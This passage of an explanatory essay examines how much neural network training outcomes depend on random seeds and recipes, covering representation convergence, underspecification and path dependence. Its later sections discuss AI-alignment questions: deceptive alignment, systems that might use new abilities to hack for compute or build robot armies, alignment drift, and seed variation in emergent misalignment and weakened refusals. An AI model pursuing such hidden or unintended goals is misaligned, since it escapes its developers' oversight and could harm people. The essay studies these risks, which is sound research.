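Even the agreement on neighbours may be rather coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that it collapses as the set of items grows, unless the number of neighbours counted grows in proportion. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, while ten out of a million are the nearest 0.001%, so the second test requires much finer agreement. The paper concludes that image and text models share coarse semantic structure but not fine detail. It also found that similarity increases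 with stronger language models but levels off for recent ones.

Other retests are more favourable. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines models that predict how an environment will change. For several pairs of good models, a simple mapping from one model's representations to the other's preserved their ability to plan, although the architecture limited how far this worked. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how representations affect a model's output. For each word, it finds the direction of internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. Since a rotation preserves all distances and angles, this is closer to the original Platonic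 claim than agreement on neighbours is. It doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues' result about the representations of images and texts, because it concerns the directions that influence outputs.

McConwell and Currie's question about the source of convergence applies here too. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had more similar representations (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity seemed to come from their shared architecture. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in how the models processed their inputs and didn't extend to their reasoning. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because CKA is sensitive to width and sample size.

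*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection. Models might well converge on a shared statistical description of whatever generated their data, but it doesn't follow that they have found a single underlying reality. The convergence view requires only the shared description. It matters more whether the models would still agree if their architecture or data changed, and we can't establish that by comparing models with similar architectures and data.

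### Functions that fill most of weight space

Another argument is meant to explain why the path of training doesn't matter. For example, a network with one weight, w, might label any number larger than w positive. If 0 is labelled negative and 10 positive in the training data, any w between 0 and 10 fits the data. Of these weights, 90% also label 9 positive. If training reaches all the fitting weights about equally often, about 90% of runs will label 9 positive, whatever path each took.

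In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether real training behaves like this. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on random batches. For each function f that fits the training data, they compared the share of training runs that end with f to the share of randomly drawn networks that compute f, counting only networks that fit the training data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already found these two shares to be close for a simple logical task.

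In the main experiment, networks learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using 10,000 examples. Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label those images. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 examples is infeasible, so they estimated the second probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes infinitely wide random networks. They sampled each distribution a million times.

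The two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which covered 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Agreement was similar for other optimizers, for photographs of clothes and for film reviews.

Their explanation is that some functions occupy many orders of magnitude more of weight space than others, so training is likely to find them. They compare this to "the arrival of the frequent" in evolution. Many gene sequences can produce the same folded RNA shape, and evolution tends to first reach the shapes that the most sequences produce. This gives Conway Morris's claim a different basis. There may be few destinations because most of the space leads to them, rather than because selection favours them over everything else.

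It also means that the convergence depends on the architecture, much as colour vision in primates and quokkas depended on inherited resources. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, the labelling with the fewest errors became more probable under both methods. The seed may have little effect because the architecture so strongly influences the outcome.

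The match between training and random sampling is weaker when no single function dominates. When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels, the labellings found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training often ended in functions that random sampling would almost never produce, and its average error was higher, at 13.4% compared with 5.8% for random sampling.

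*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) examines a stricter version of the idea, the strong volume hypothesis, which says that the chance of ending at a given set of weights depends only on their loss and on how likely they were to be drawn at initialization. This is true in principle of a variant of gradient descent with added noise, but only after an unrealistically long mixing time, the time a run needs before its outcome no longer depends on its starting point. The paper favours a weaker version, in which the optimizer only has to sample low-loss weights reasonably fairly.

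Even where the match is good, it is only between probabilities. A few tens of likely labellings is tiny compared with 10³⁰, but the recipe still doesn't determine which of them a run will produce. The number of likely labellings also grows quickly with the size of the test set. Suppose the most common labelling of 100 images has a probability of 10%. If errors on different images are roughly independent, as Mingard and colleagues found, the most common labelling of 10,000 similar images would have a probability of about 0.1¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Two runs would be unlikely to agree on all 10,000. The argument therefore supports convergence on a kind of function, simple and with few errors, rather than on one function.

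### What the view can concede

A defender of convergence can accept most of the evidence that the weights are contingent. Early noise can determine which basin training ends in, and one changed weight can alter hundreds of predictions, but neither has to make the network worse. Networks with different weights can compute the same function, as the two networks that compute the absolute value of x show.

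The dispute is therefore partly about which level of outcome matters. McConwell and Currie note the same difficulty in biology. Primates and quokkas converged if the trait is "vision with three pigments", but perhaps not if the trait includes which pigments they are. Similarly, Jordan's networks converged in accuracy but not in the labels they gave to particular images. Someone choosing a classifier for its average accuracy can ignore the seed, but it matters to a developer who wants to average the weights of two networks, or to someone whose photograph is the one that 36.2% of the networks classify correctly.

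## Which alternatives count when we ask whether an outcome could have differed

A claim that training is contingent has to specify a range of alternatives as well as a level of outcome. A classifier's accuracy might be the same for every seed but change with the step size. If nothing is allowed to vary, every weight must come out the same. Wong thinks that most accounts of contingency neglect the range of alternatives, and that some therefore count an outcome as contingent even though it could not have failed to happen.

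### A sensitive start that never varies

His objection applies to the causal-dependence sense and to the related idea of sensitivity to initial conditions, because both can hold even if those conditions never vary.

Wong illustrates this with St Pancras station in London, where trains leave for Paris, Brussels and Amsterdam. If every track to Paris goes through Lille, then reaching Paris depends on passing through Lille. The platforms are side by side, so a passenger who takes a few steps the wrong way can end up in the wrong country. This rarely happens, because passengers read the signs and listen to the announcements, and engineers maintain the trains and tracks. A passenger's destination is therefore easy to predict, even though it is very sensitive to where they board.

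The example separates two quantities. Trajectory propensity is the probability that a system takes a given trajectory. Wong calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the successive states along that trajectory. At the station, it depends on the signs and the maintenance. Counterfactual robustness is the extent to which an outcome would still occur if earlier conditions changed. For the outcome of arriving in Paris, it depends on whether a passenger could get there by another line if the usual one closed, even if the usual line is so reliable that nobody ever needs the other.

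In a second example, a bowl has two wells, and a marble released on the left or right ends in the well on that side. The person releasing it is right-handed and nearly always releases it on the right. The shape of the bowl explains why the side matters, but the marble usually ends up on the right because of the person's handedness, which has nothing to do with the bowl.

A laboratory that always uses 42 as its seed is like the right-handed person. A slightly different initial weight might lead to another basin, but the laboratory never changes it, so it gets the same network every time as long as its runs repeat exactly. Someone who studied only this laboratory's networks would see no variation and might attribute features to the recipe that come from the seed.

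Treating the seed as part of the system does not let us ignore the laboratory's habits, because we would still need the probability that someone chooses 42. Wong makes the same argument about handedness, where the enlarged model would still need a probability that the person is right-handed.

### Probability within a stated range

Wong himself proposes that how contingent an outcome is depends on its probability within a stated range of alternatives, which he calls the modal range. If the probability is 0 or 1, the outcome is not contingent in that range. Between those limits, the less probable an outcome is, the more contingent it is.

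Suppose a developer trains a language model 100 times, each with a different random seed, and 30 of the resulting models have some trait, such as a habit of flattering the user. If each seed is equally likely to be chosen, the probability of the trait is 0.3. But if the developer exactly repeats one of the runs, the probability is 1 if its seed produced the trait the first time and 0 if it didn't.

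Now suppose that a laboratory uses seed 7 in nine runs out of ten and otherwise draws one of the 100 seeds at random. The total probability adds up all the routes to the trait:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93

| Range of alternatives | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|
| The 100 seeds, each equally likely | 0.3 |
| Exact replays of seed 7 | 1 |
| Exact replays of seed 8 | 0 |
| The laboratory that favours seed 7 | 0.93 |

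All four figures correctly describe the same recipe. For Wong, which range to use depends on the investigator's purpose. Someone who wants to know what this laboratory will produce next needs 0.93, while someone at another laboratory who plans to copy the recipe with a fresh seed needs 0.3.

Some ranges of alternatives are too narrow to be interesting. The philosopher Ian Hacking made this point about the claim that any successful science would reach the same results as ours. According to Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, Hacking asked how much the claim may hold fixed. If we compare ourselves only with alien physicists who ask our questions, use our instruments and share our assumptions, the claim is only that nearly identical investigations give nearly identical results. A claim that training converges would be just as empty if the only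 evidence came from runs that share a seed.

Comparing two ranges of alternatives can show whether an event made a difference. If a trait appears in 30% of runs both with and without a certain dataset, the dataset made no difference to the trait's probability. Wong reads the replays of Lenski's bacteria in this way. Only ancestors from after about generation 20,000 re-evolved the ability to feed on citrate, so the researchers inferred that a rare mutation had arisen around then and made the ability easy to evolve. Replays that start after the mutation cover a narrower range, in which the ability is less contingent. Frankle and colleagues narrowed the range in the same way by copying networks later in training.

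This account puts a weaker condition on history than Desjardins's, which requires the probability of the outcome to depend on which past occurred. For instance, when the one-weight network trains on ½w² before noisy batches of C, the outcome is contingent under Wong's account, but its probability doesn't depend on the initial weight. Wong doesn't claim that his account is better than Desjardins's, and suggests that we may need both.

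Under the proposal, an outcome that one run in a billion reaches is almost as contingent as possible, but an outcome that no run could reach isn't contingent at all. This is odd, because we couldn't tell the two apart with any feasible number of runs.

### How little a few runs establish

Even a common trait can escape notice. If a trait has probability p and the seeds are independent draws from the range, the chance that n runs all lack it is

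(1 − p)ⁿ

A developer who trained only three models would miss the trait that has probability 0.3 about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

To find out how common an unseen trait could be, we can look for the value of p at which missing it in every run would have a chance of only 5%. This is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of three runs has a trait, the trait's probability may still be as high as about 63%, because a trait with that probability would be absent from all three runs about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

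| Runs, none with the trait | 95% upper bound on its probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

Beyond about ten runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. If an outcome occurred in none of Jordan's 60,000 networks, the bound on its probability would therefore be about 1 in 20,000. LeDoux's single failed run on the large sums with reshuffled data is compatible with a success rate of up to 95% for such runs.

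If an outcome never occurs in a set of replays, that puts an upper bound on its probability but doesn't show that the probability is zero. In the bacterial replays, no early ancestor evolved the use of citrate, but the original population passed through the same early generations and did evolve it later.

Estimating a trait's probability from a sample of runs also leaves a margin of error. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen seeds produce the trait, its probability over all seeds could plausibly be between about 21% and 40%. These figures apply only to the range from which the seeds were drawn. Fifty runs of one recipe do not bound how often the trait would appear with a longer warm-up or different data.

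### Path dependence in AI alignment

The choice of range is central to a debate in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. This is much broader than Page's definition, which is in terms of order.

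One of their main concerns is how a model's goals will carry over to situations where nobody can check its behaviour. Suppose developers train AI systems to automate a factory, and the systems later become able to build a robot army or hack into computers for more processing power. Several goals could have produced the same good work in the factory, so the developers can't tell from that work which goal the systems will pursue with their new abilities.

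If path dependence is high, developers could examine a model's goal partway through training, while the model is still simple enough to understand, and expect the goal to persist. To predict the goal before training, they would have to work out what the model learns first and how that affects what it learns next. If path dependence is low, later training could replace the goal they found, but they could predict the result by comparing possible finished models, for instance by asking which of two networks solves the task with fewer components.

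Both styles of prediction appear elsewhere in the alignment literature. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that a model is very unlikely to behave well during training only to protect some other goal if it understands the intended goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed. His forecast therefore depends on which develops first. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) instead compares possible solutions without following the steps of a training run, using a Bayesian theory of how learning systems select among them. The theory predicts that a simpler, less accurate model can sometimes be selected over an accurate but more complex one, and the paper warns that the simple solution may be dangerous.

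Hebbar and Hubinger think that high path dependence would make early safety checks more reliable and early interventions more effective. But two laboratories with slightly different procedures might then get models with different goals, so laboratories might have to copy a safe procedure very precisely.

Hebbar and Hubinger list eight properties under the heading of path dependence, including variation between seeds, sensitivity to small changes in the training set-up, and sensitivity to early interventions. They acknowledge that the eight could vary separately, but suspect that a "general factor of path dependence" underlies them. They also ask whether there is a trade-off between predicting the final model from its state halfway through training and predicting it from the result of another run.

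In the one-weight network, the weight partway through training and the result of another run can both predict the final weight, or both fail to. If the weight always starts at 0.3, its value partway through and the result of any other run both correctly predict that it will end at +1. If the network trains on ½w² first and then on noisy batches of C, neither the weight at the changeover nor another run's result predicts where it will end.

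In a comment on the post, Robert Kirk questions whether machine learning as a whole has high or low path dependence. He thinks some training processes are highly path-dependent and others are not. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, often gives quite different results with different seeds. He adds that low path dependence is hard to prove, because it would require showing that two models behave alike on practically all inputs. He would rather treat path dependence as a property of individual training processes, one that developers could try to raise or lower. Hubinger agrees that path dependence probably varies between processes.

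Martin makes a similar objection to the debate about science. Hacking had asked readers to rate, from one to five, how contingent they thought science was. One person may think that science could have had different methods but not different interpretations, while another thinks the reverse. Neither believes in more contingency than the other, so a single scale can't represent their disagreement. Martin recommends asking which part of science is contingent, and on what.

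### Typical runs and deliberate interventions

In another exchange in the comments, someone suggested betting on these questions and said they expected "basically no path dependence" in most current architectures, because results replicate so well.

A second commenter offered to take the other side of the bet and described an experiment in which a two-layer network, 500 units wide, learned a boundary between classes in a toy dataset. The network learned one boundary under ordinary training and another with an L1 regularizer, which penalizes the total size of the weights. When training used the regularizer for only about the first 100 steps, the network settled on a boundary that then lasted for at least 5,000 steps. The commenter took this as evidence that even a simple early intervention can have a lasting effect.

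The second commenter also rejected the argument from replication. Suppose all but one in 10¹⁵ random initializations lead to the same end state. Replications would practically always agree, but a simple change early in training might still lead to the rare alternative. An intervention that makes an outcome of probability p certain supplies

log₂(1/p) bits

This is the number of fair coin tosses one would have to predict correctly to be equally lucky. It is about 50 bits for one chance in 10¹⁵, but only 1.7 bits for a trait that 30% of seeds already have.

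The first commenter agreed that a deliberate 50-bit intervention could probably redirect training, but wouldn't call that path dependence. The path makes almost no difference to the result across the runs that a training process normally produces.

By then the two no longer disagreed about how training behaves. The first commenter varied only the seed, while the second also varied the recipe. Both can be right about the same network. Suppose the one-weight network always starts between 0.2 and 0.4 and trains on C with noisy batches. Every run ends at +1, so the outcome is robust to changes of seed. Now suppose each run begins with five steps on B, the loss that pulls the weight towards −1. Each step moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to −1, so after five steps it is between about −0.17 and −0.29. Every run then ends at −1, so changing the recipe has raised the probability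 of that outcome from 0 to 1.

It is less clear which range of alternatives should decide whether training is path-dependent. If the rare outcome requires an intervention that someone found by deliberate search, a laboratory is unlikely to make that intervention by chance. But a hundred steps of regularization is an ordinary intervention. Laboratories choose different penalties and schedules for reasons unrelated to a model's goals, and those choices might unintentionally redirect training. Hebbar and Hubinger list small differences in set-up separately from both seeds and early interventions, and these differences are the ones that matter for whether two laboratories will get similar models.

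The regularizer experiment is weak evidence. The commenter described one boundary for each treatment and didn't give the number of seeds. Nobody could confirm by sampling that an outcome has a probability below one in 10¹⁵, because this would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ runs even if the outcome never occurred. The experiment also doesn't test order in Page's sense, because the commenter didn't compare early regularization with the same amount of regularization at the end.

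Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, proposed examining an existing set of runs instead. It contains five runs each of two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, with different seeds and 600 checkpoints. Five runs are enough to find common differences between seeds, but a trait that none of them had could still occur in 45% of runs.

Nanda also mentioned some evidence against path dependence. Language models suddenly form induction heads, components that help them continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. This happens at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes and architectures. In his experience, though, the timing is very sensitive to how the model encodes the positions of words, so the result doesn't hold for every change in architecture.

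Another commenter suggested looking at a different kind of variation, which comes from feedback in reinforcement learning. A model's actions affect what it trains on next, so a small early difference in behaviour can change the later data. This doesn't happen in ordinary pre-training on a fixed body of text. The commenter expected such feedback to produce the path dependence that matters most for safety. If so, how much path dependence matters for safety would depend on how developers train future systems.

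### Later versions of the question

*Narrow finetuning is different* (2025) lists path dependence as one reason why fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples may not have the same effect as including those examples in a broader mix of data. This comparison is closer to Page's sense of path dependence than the regularizer experiment is, because it varies when the model trains on the examples and what other data surrounds them.

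The Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research discusses on its blog, concerns a much wider range of alternatives. Under this hypothesis, an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications to its weights or memory, even if its developers keep selecting modifications that make it look aligned by fixed and unreliable measures. In Wong's terms, misalignment would be highly probable across long sequences of modifications, and the details of any one sequence would matter little. A trait could therefore vary greatly between seeds at the end of training and still end up much the same in most systems that developers go on modifying.

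*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests an early intervention of the kind that interested Hebbar and Hubinger. It reports that adding more text about misaligned AI to a model's pre-training data raised the model's rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 51% on questions that matched the added documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines how widely such effects extend when the intervention comes in midtraining, a stage between pre-training and final fine-tuning. It uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the worry that models trained on stories of misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave themselves.

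These interventions change the data deliberately, so they test the second commenter's claim but not the first's. A rise of six points also falls far short of the redirection that the second commenter had in mind. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* reflect eight different wordings of the prompt, not repeated training runs. If new seeds alone moved the rate by several points, we couldn't separate the effect of the added text from the effect of the seed by comparing one model trained with the text and one trained without it. We would need several seeds under each condition.

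## Whether differences between runs reach behaviour

Training with several seeds helps only if the test can detect differences between the resulting networks. Jordan's image classifiers had almost the same true accuracy on new images of the same kind. To look for other differences, researchers train many networks with one recipe and check that they score alike on ordinary test data. They then test the networks on inputs where different ways of solving the task give different answers.

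### A hundred runs of one language model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. The runs differed only in the order of the pairs and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of the model.

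On ordinary MNLI pairs that were new to them, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 networks got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all of the other's words. This often works, but "The nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot thanked the nurse". A network that relies entirely on the shortcut gets every such pair wrong, while random guessing gets half of them right.

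| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the pilot | The pilot thanked the nurse | No | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The nurse beside the pilot thanked the guard | The guard thanked the pilot | No | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The nurse was thanked by the pilot | The nurse thanked the pilot | No | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The nurse was thanked by the pilot | The pilot thanked the nurse | Yes | 99% | 100% | 100% |

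The networks differed widely on only one of HANS's six main categories, the pairs in which the two sentences share words but the second doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. Accuracy also varied on some narrower groups of pairs within the other categories, in one case from 14% to 70%. Nearly every network made the same mistake on passive sentences, so runs can also converge on a wrong answer.

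An ordinary test can miss such differences. If 1% of the MNLI pairs had required a network to tell subject from object, a network that got 66% of those pairs right would have scored only 0.66 points higher on the whole test than one that got none right. That is about half the range of MNLI scores that McCoy and colleagues observed.

### How the training data leave a choice open

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that attract the network equally, so the initial weights and the data order decide which one it reaches. A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its output is

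a × s + b × o

where s is 1 if the structure of the sentences supports the conclusion, and o is 1 if the words overlap. Otherwise each is 0. The target is 1 when the second sentence follows and 0 when it doesn't. If s and o always agree in the training data, any weights with a + b = 1 fit perfectly. The slopes for a and b are then always equal, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes.

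A run that starts at a = 0.3 and b = −0.1 therefore ends at a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. A run that starts with the two values exchanged ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.7. Both networks make no errors on ordinary test data. When the words overlap but the structure doesn't support the conclusion, the first network outputs 0.3 and the second 0.7, so with a cut-off of 0.5 only the second wrongly predicts that the conclusion follows.

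If the training data also included such a pair, with a target of 0, both runs would end at a = 1 and b = 0. Without that pair, weight decay would also make the runs agree, by shrinking the difference between a and b until the weights were equal. Runs can therefore behave alike even where the data don't determine the behaviour, because another part of the training procedure does. The networks that failed on passive sentences all started from the same pre-trained weights, which may have given them the same bias.

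D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a recipe underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from a mismatch between training and use. In one earlier case of such a mismatch, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Because the marks predicted the label in the training data, we would expect every accurate network to use them, whatever its seed, whereas networks from an underspecified recipe can have different faults.

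Even in a model with two parameters, an open choice can have large consequences. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But if nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the share of people infected at the peak is

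1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

This is about 30% for the first pair of values and 5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early case counts by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

### Stress tests from photographs to hospital records

To find out how common underspecification is, D'Amour and colleagues retrained several kinds of network and gave them what they call stress tests. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, changing only the seed. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If each copy's errors were independent, as they nearly were in Jordan's experiments, the standard deviation on 50,000 images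 would be at most about 0.22 points. Some copies must therefore be better than others at recognizing pixelated images.

The problem persisted after pre-training on a much larger set of photographs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a bigger network from one pre-trained checkpoint. The standard deviation of their accuracy was again 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, but 1.9 points on photographs with very low contrast. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, the standard deviation was small, at 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for the bigger network, but both figures were larger than chance would produce.

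With language models, D'Amour and colleagues varied the pre-training seed as well. They pre-trained BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. All 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a task that involved working out which person a pronoun referred to. They also measured how closely each network's treatment of "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in different professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy. Networks from the same pre-training run tended to resemble one another, so the pre-training seed still mattered after fine-tuning.

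The medical results are closer to practical use but less certain. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions seemed to differ in how well they performed on particular skin types, but sampling noise could explain the spread for three of the four types tested. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, but chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in 11% of sets of four tests, assuming the tests are independent. D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory.

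They also studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on when staff had ordered blood tests, to a degree that varied between runs. A version trained without the time of day did equally well on ordinary test data. Developers could therefore remove at least part of this dependence without losing accuracy, but only if they knew to look for it.

### The rule and the loss basin

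The chance events early in training that determine a run's loss basin might also determine which rule it learns. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, 2022) measured the ordinary MNLI loss along the straight line between each pair of McCoy's 100 networks. The networks fell into two clusters, with higher loss barriers between the clusters than within them.

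| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster (12 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy where words overlap but the conclusion doesn't follow | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The networks in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to sentence structure, although this sometimes led them to wrongly accept any complete clause within a sentence as a valid conclusion. Neither cluster had fully learned the task, since guessing would have scored 50% on the overlap test.

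Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times to recognize questions with the same meaning, and again found two clusters. As training continued, networks near the centre of a cluster settled more firmly in it, while some near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster. Most runs thus seem to get trapped in their basin. Juneja and colleagues also tried renumbering the units, but their method didn't remove the separation between the clusters.

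The link between basin and rule is only a correlation, and ordinary accuracy also differed between the clusters, so the smaller cluster may just contain worse networks. Juneja and colleagues reply that networks that avoided the mistake about complete clauses tended to do worse on ordinary pairs, which suggests a difference in strategy as well as quality. For the question task, though, they found that the barriers were more closely related to ordinary performance than to performance on reworded questions. The two clusters' average scores on reworded questions differed by only about one point.

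The clusters also depended on the training procedure. RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT but longer pre-training, showed no clear clusters and did better on the overlap test. Training BERT's classifier on its own before fine-tuning the whole network largely removed the clusters as well. Both changes come before the main fine-tuning, so a better starting point may determine some outcomes that the data don't, and that would otherwise depend on chance.

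### Fifty pre-training runs

Most of these studies varied only the fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the results of pre-training vary. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with 50 complete pre-training runs of Pythia models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined both the initial weights and which data went into each batch.

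Most measurements varied little between runs. At each model size, the runs generally reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions and improved at similar points in training. Small classifiers that read grammatical information from the models' internal activity also gave similar results across seeds.

Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa:

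κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If models choose each of four options equally often, they agree by chance 25% of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to about 63% of questions. The models were small and often wrong, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Average loss can hide such differences. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of 300-million-weight models had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across five runs. Yet combining models from different runs improved the results, so their predictions must have differed.

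Two of the fifty Pythia runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy on at least one task was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Statistics of their weights diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so this wasn't a practical early warning.

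An outlying run can lack a whole skill, as some of Zhao and colleagues' seeds did. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested seeds 1 to 5 of the 410-million-weight Pythia model on choosing the right name to complete a sentence, and one of the five never learned to do it. Both outliers are among these five seeds, so the failure may have the same cause as their poor accuracy.

Measures of gender bias also varied widely across the Pythia seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. D'Amour and colleagues' five pre-trained BERT-large models differed by up to 3.35 points on a stereotype benchmark, more than the gap between the top six models on its public leaderboard. Some of that spread could also come from the benchmark's choice of test sentences.

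### Misalignment and refusal across seeds

Researchers have started to ask whether traits that matter for safety also vary between seeds. One such trait is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models for it, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion weights, with two seeds for all but one model. It compared alignment scores after fine-tuning on secure and on insecure code. A positive difference in scores means the insecure code made the model more misaligned.

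| Model | Weights | Difference, first seed | Difference, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 |

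Results without a p-value in the table were statistically significant. The paper counts the first two models as consistently misaligned. It counts the next three as inconsistent because only one seed of each gave a significant result. It found no emergent misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or in five other models with two seeds.

The seeds differed less than the word "inconsistent" suggests. In all three inconsistent models, the effect had the same direction in both seeds, and one of the non-significant results narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Still, the difference between the two seeds was about as large as the smaller effect, and in one case larger. A researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded either that there was an effect or that there wasn't, depending on the seed. Two seeds are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

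A study of refusals used more seeds but smaller models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times on the same data. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. The largest spread between seeds was in a Llama model with a billion weights, whose harmfulness score after four epochs on a general set of instructions ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A developer who ran any one of the five seeds would have seen that fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards, but the estimate of the damage would have depended on the seed.

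Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternative outcomes by changing the learning schedule instead. For one narrow dataset, they found no strong run that had better broad alignment while fitting the data equally well. They could also partly predict a model's alignment on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning. These results fit the view that the data and the starting model largely determine the outcome, but they don't rule out a better outcome that these schedules didn't reach.

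Small changes to the training data may matter more than the choice of seed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. This result is about varying the data, so it doesn't show how much behaviour varies between seeds when the data is fixed.

Researchers who study these traits often don't measure the spread between seeds or don't report it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used one seed for each fine-tuning configuration and notes that its error margins don't cover variation between training seeds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used three seeds but reports only their mean. A mean misalignment rate of 10% could come from three runs at 10% or from runs at 0%, 0% and 30%, and a developer would want to treat these cases very differently. *Identically Trained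 Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) says that earlier work on refusal had never compared runs of the same data recipe.

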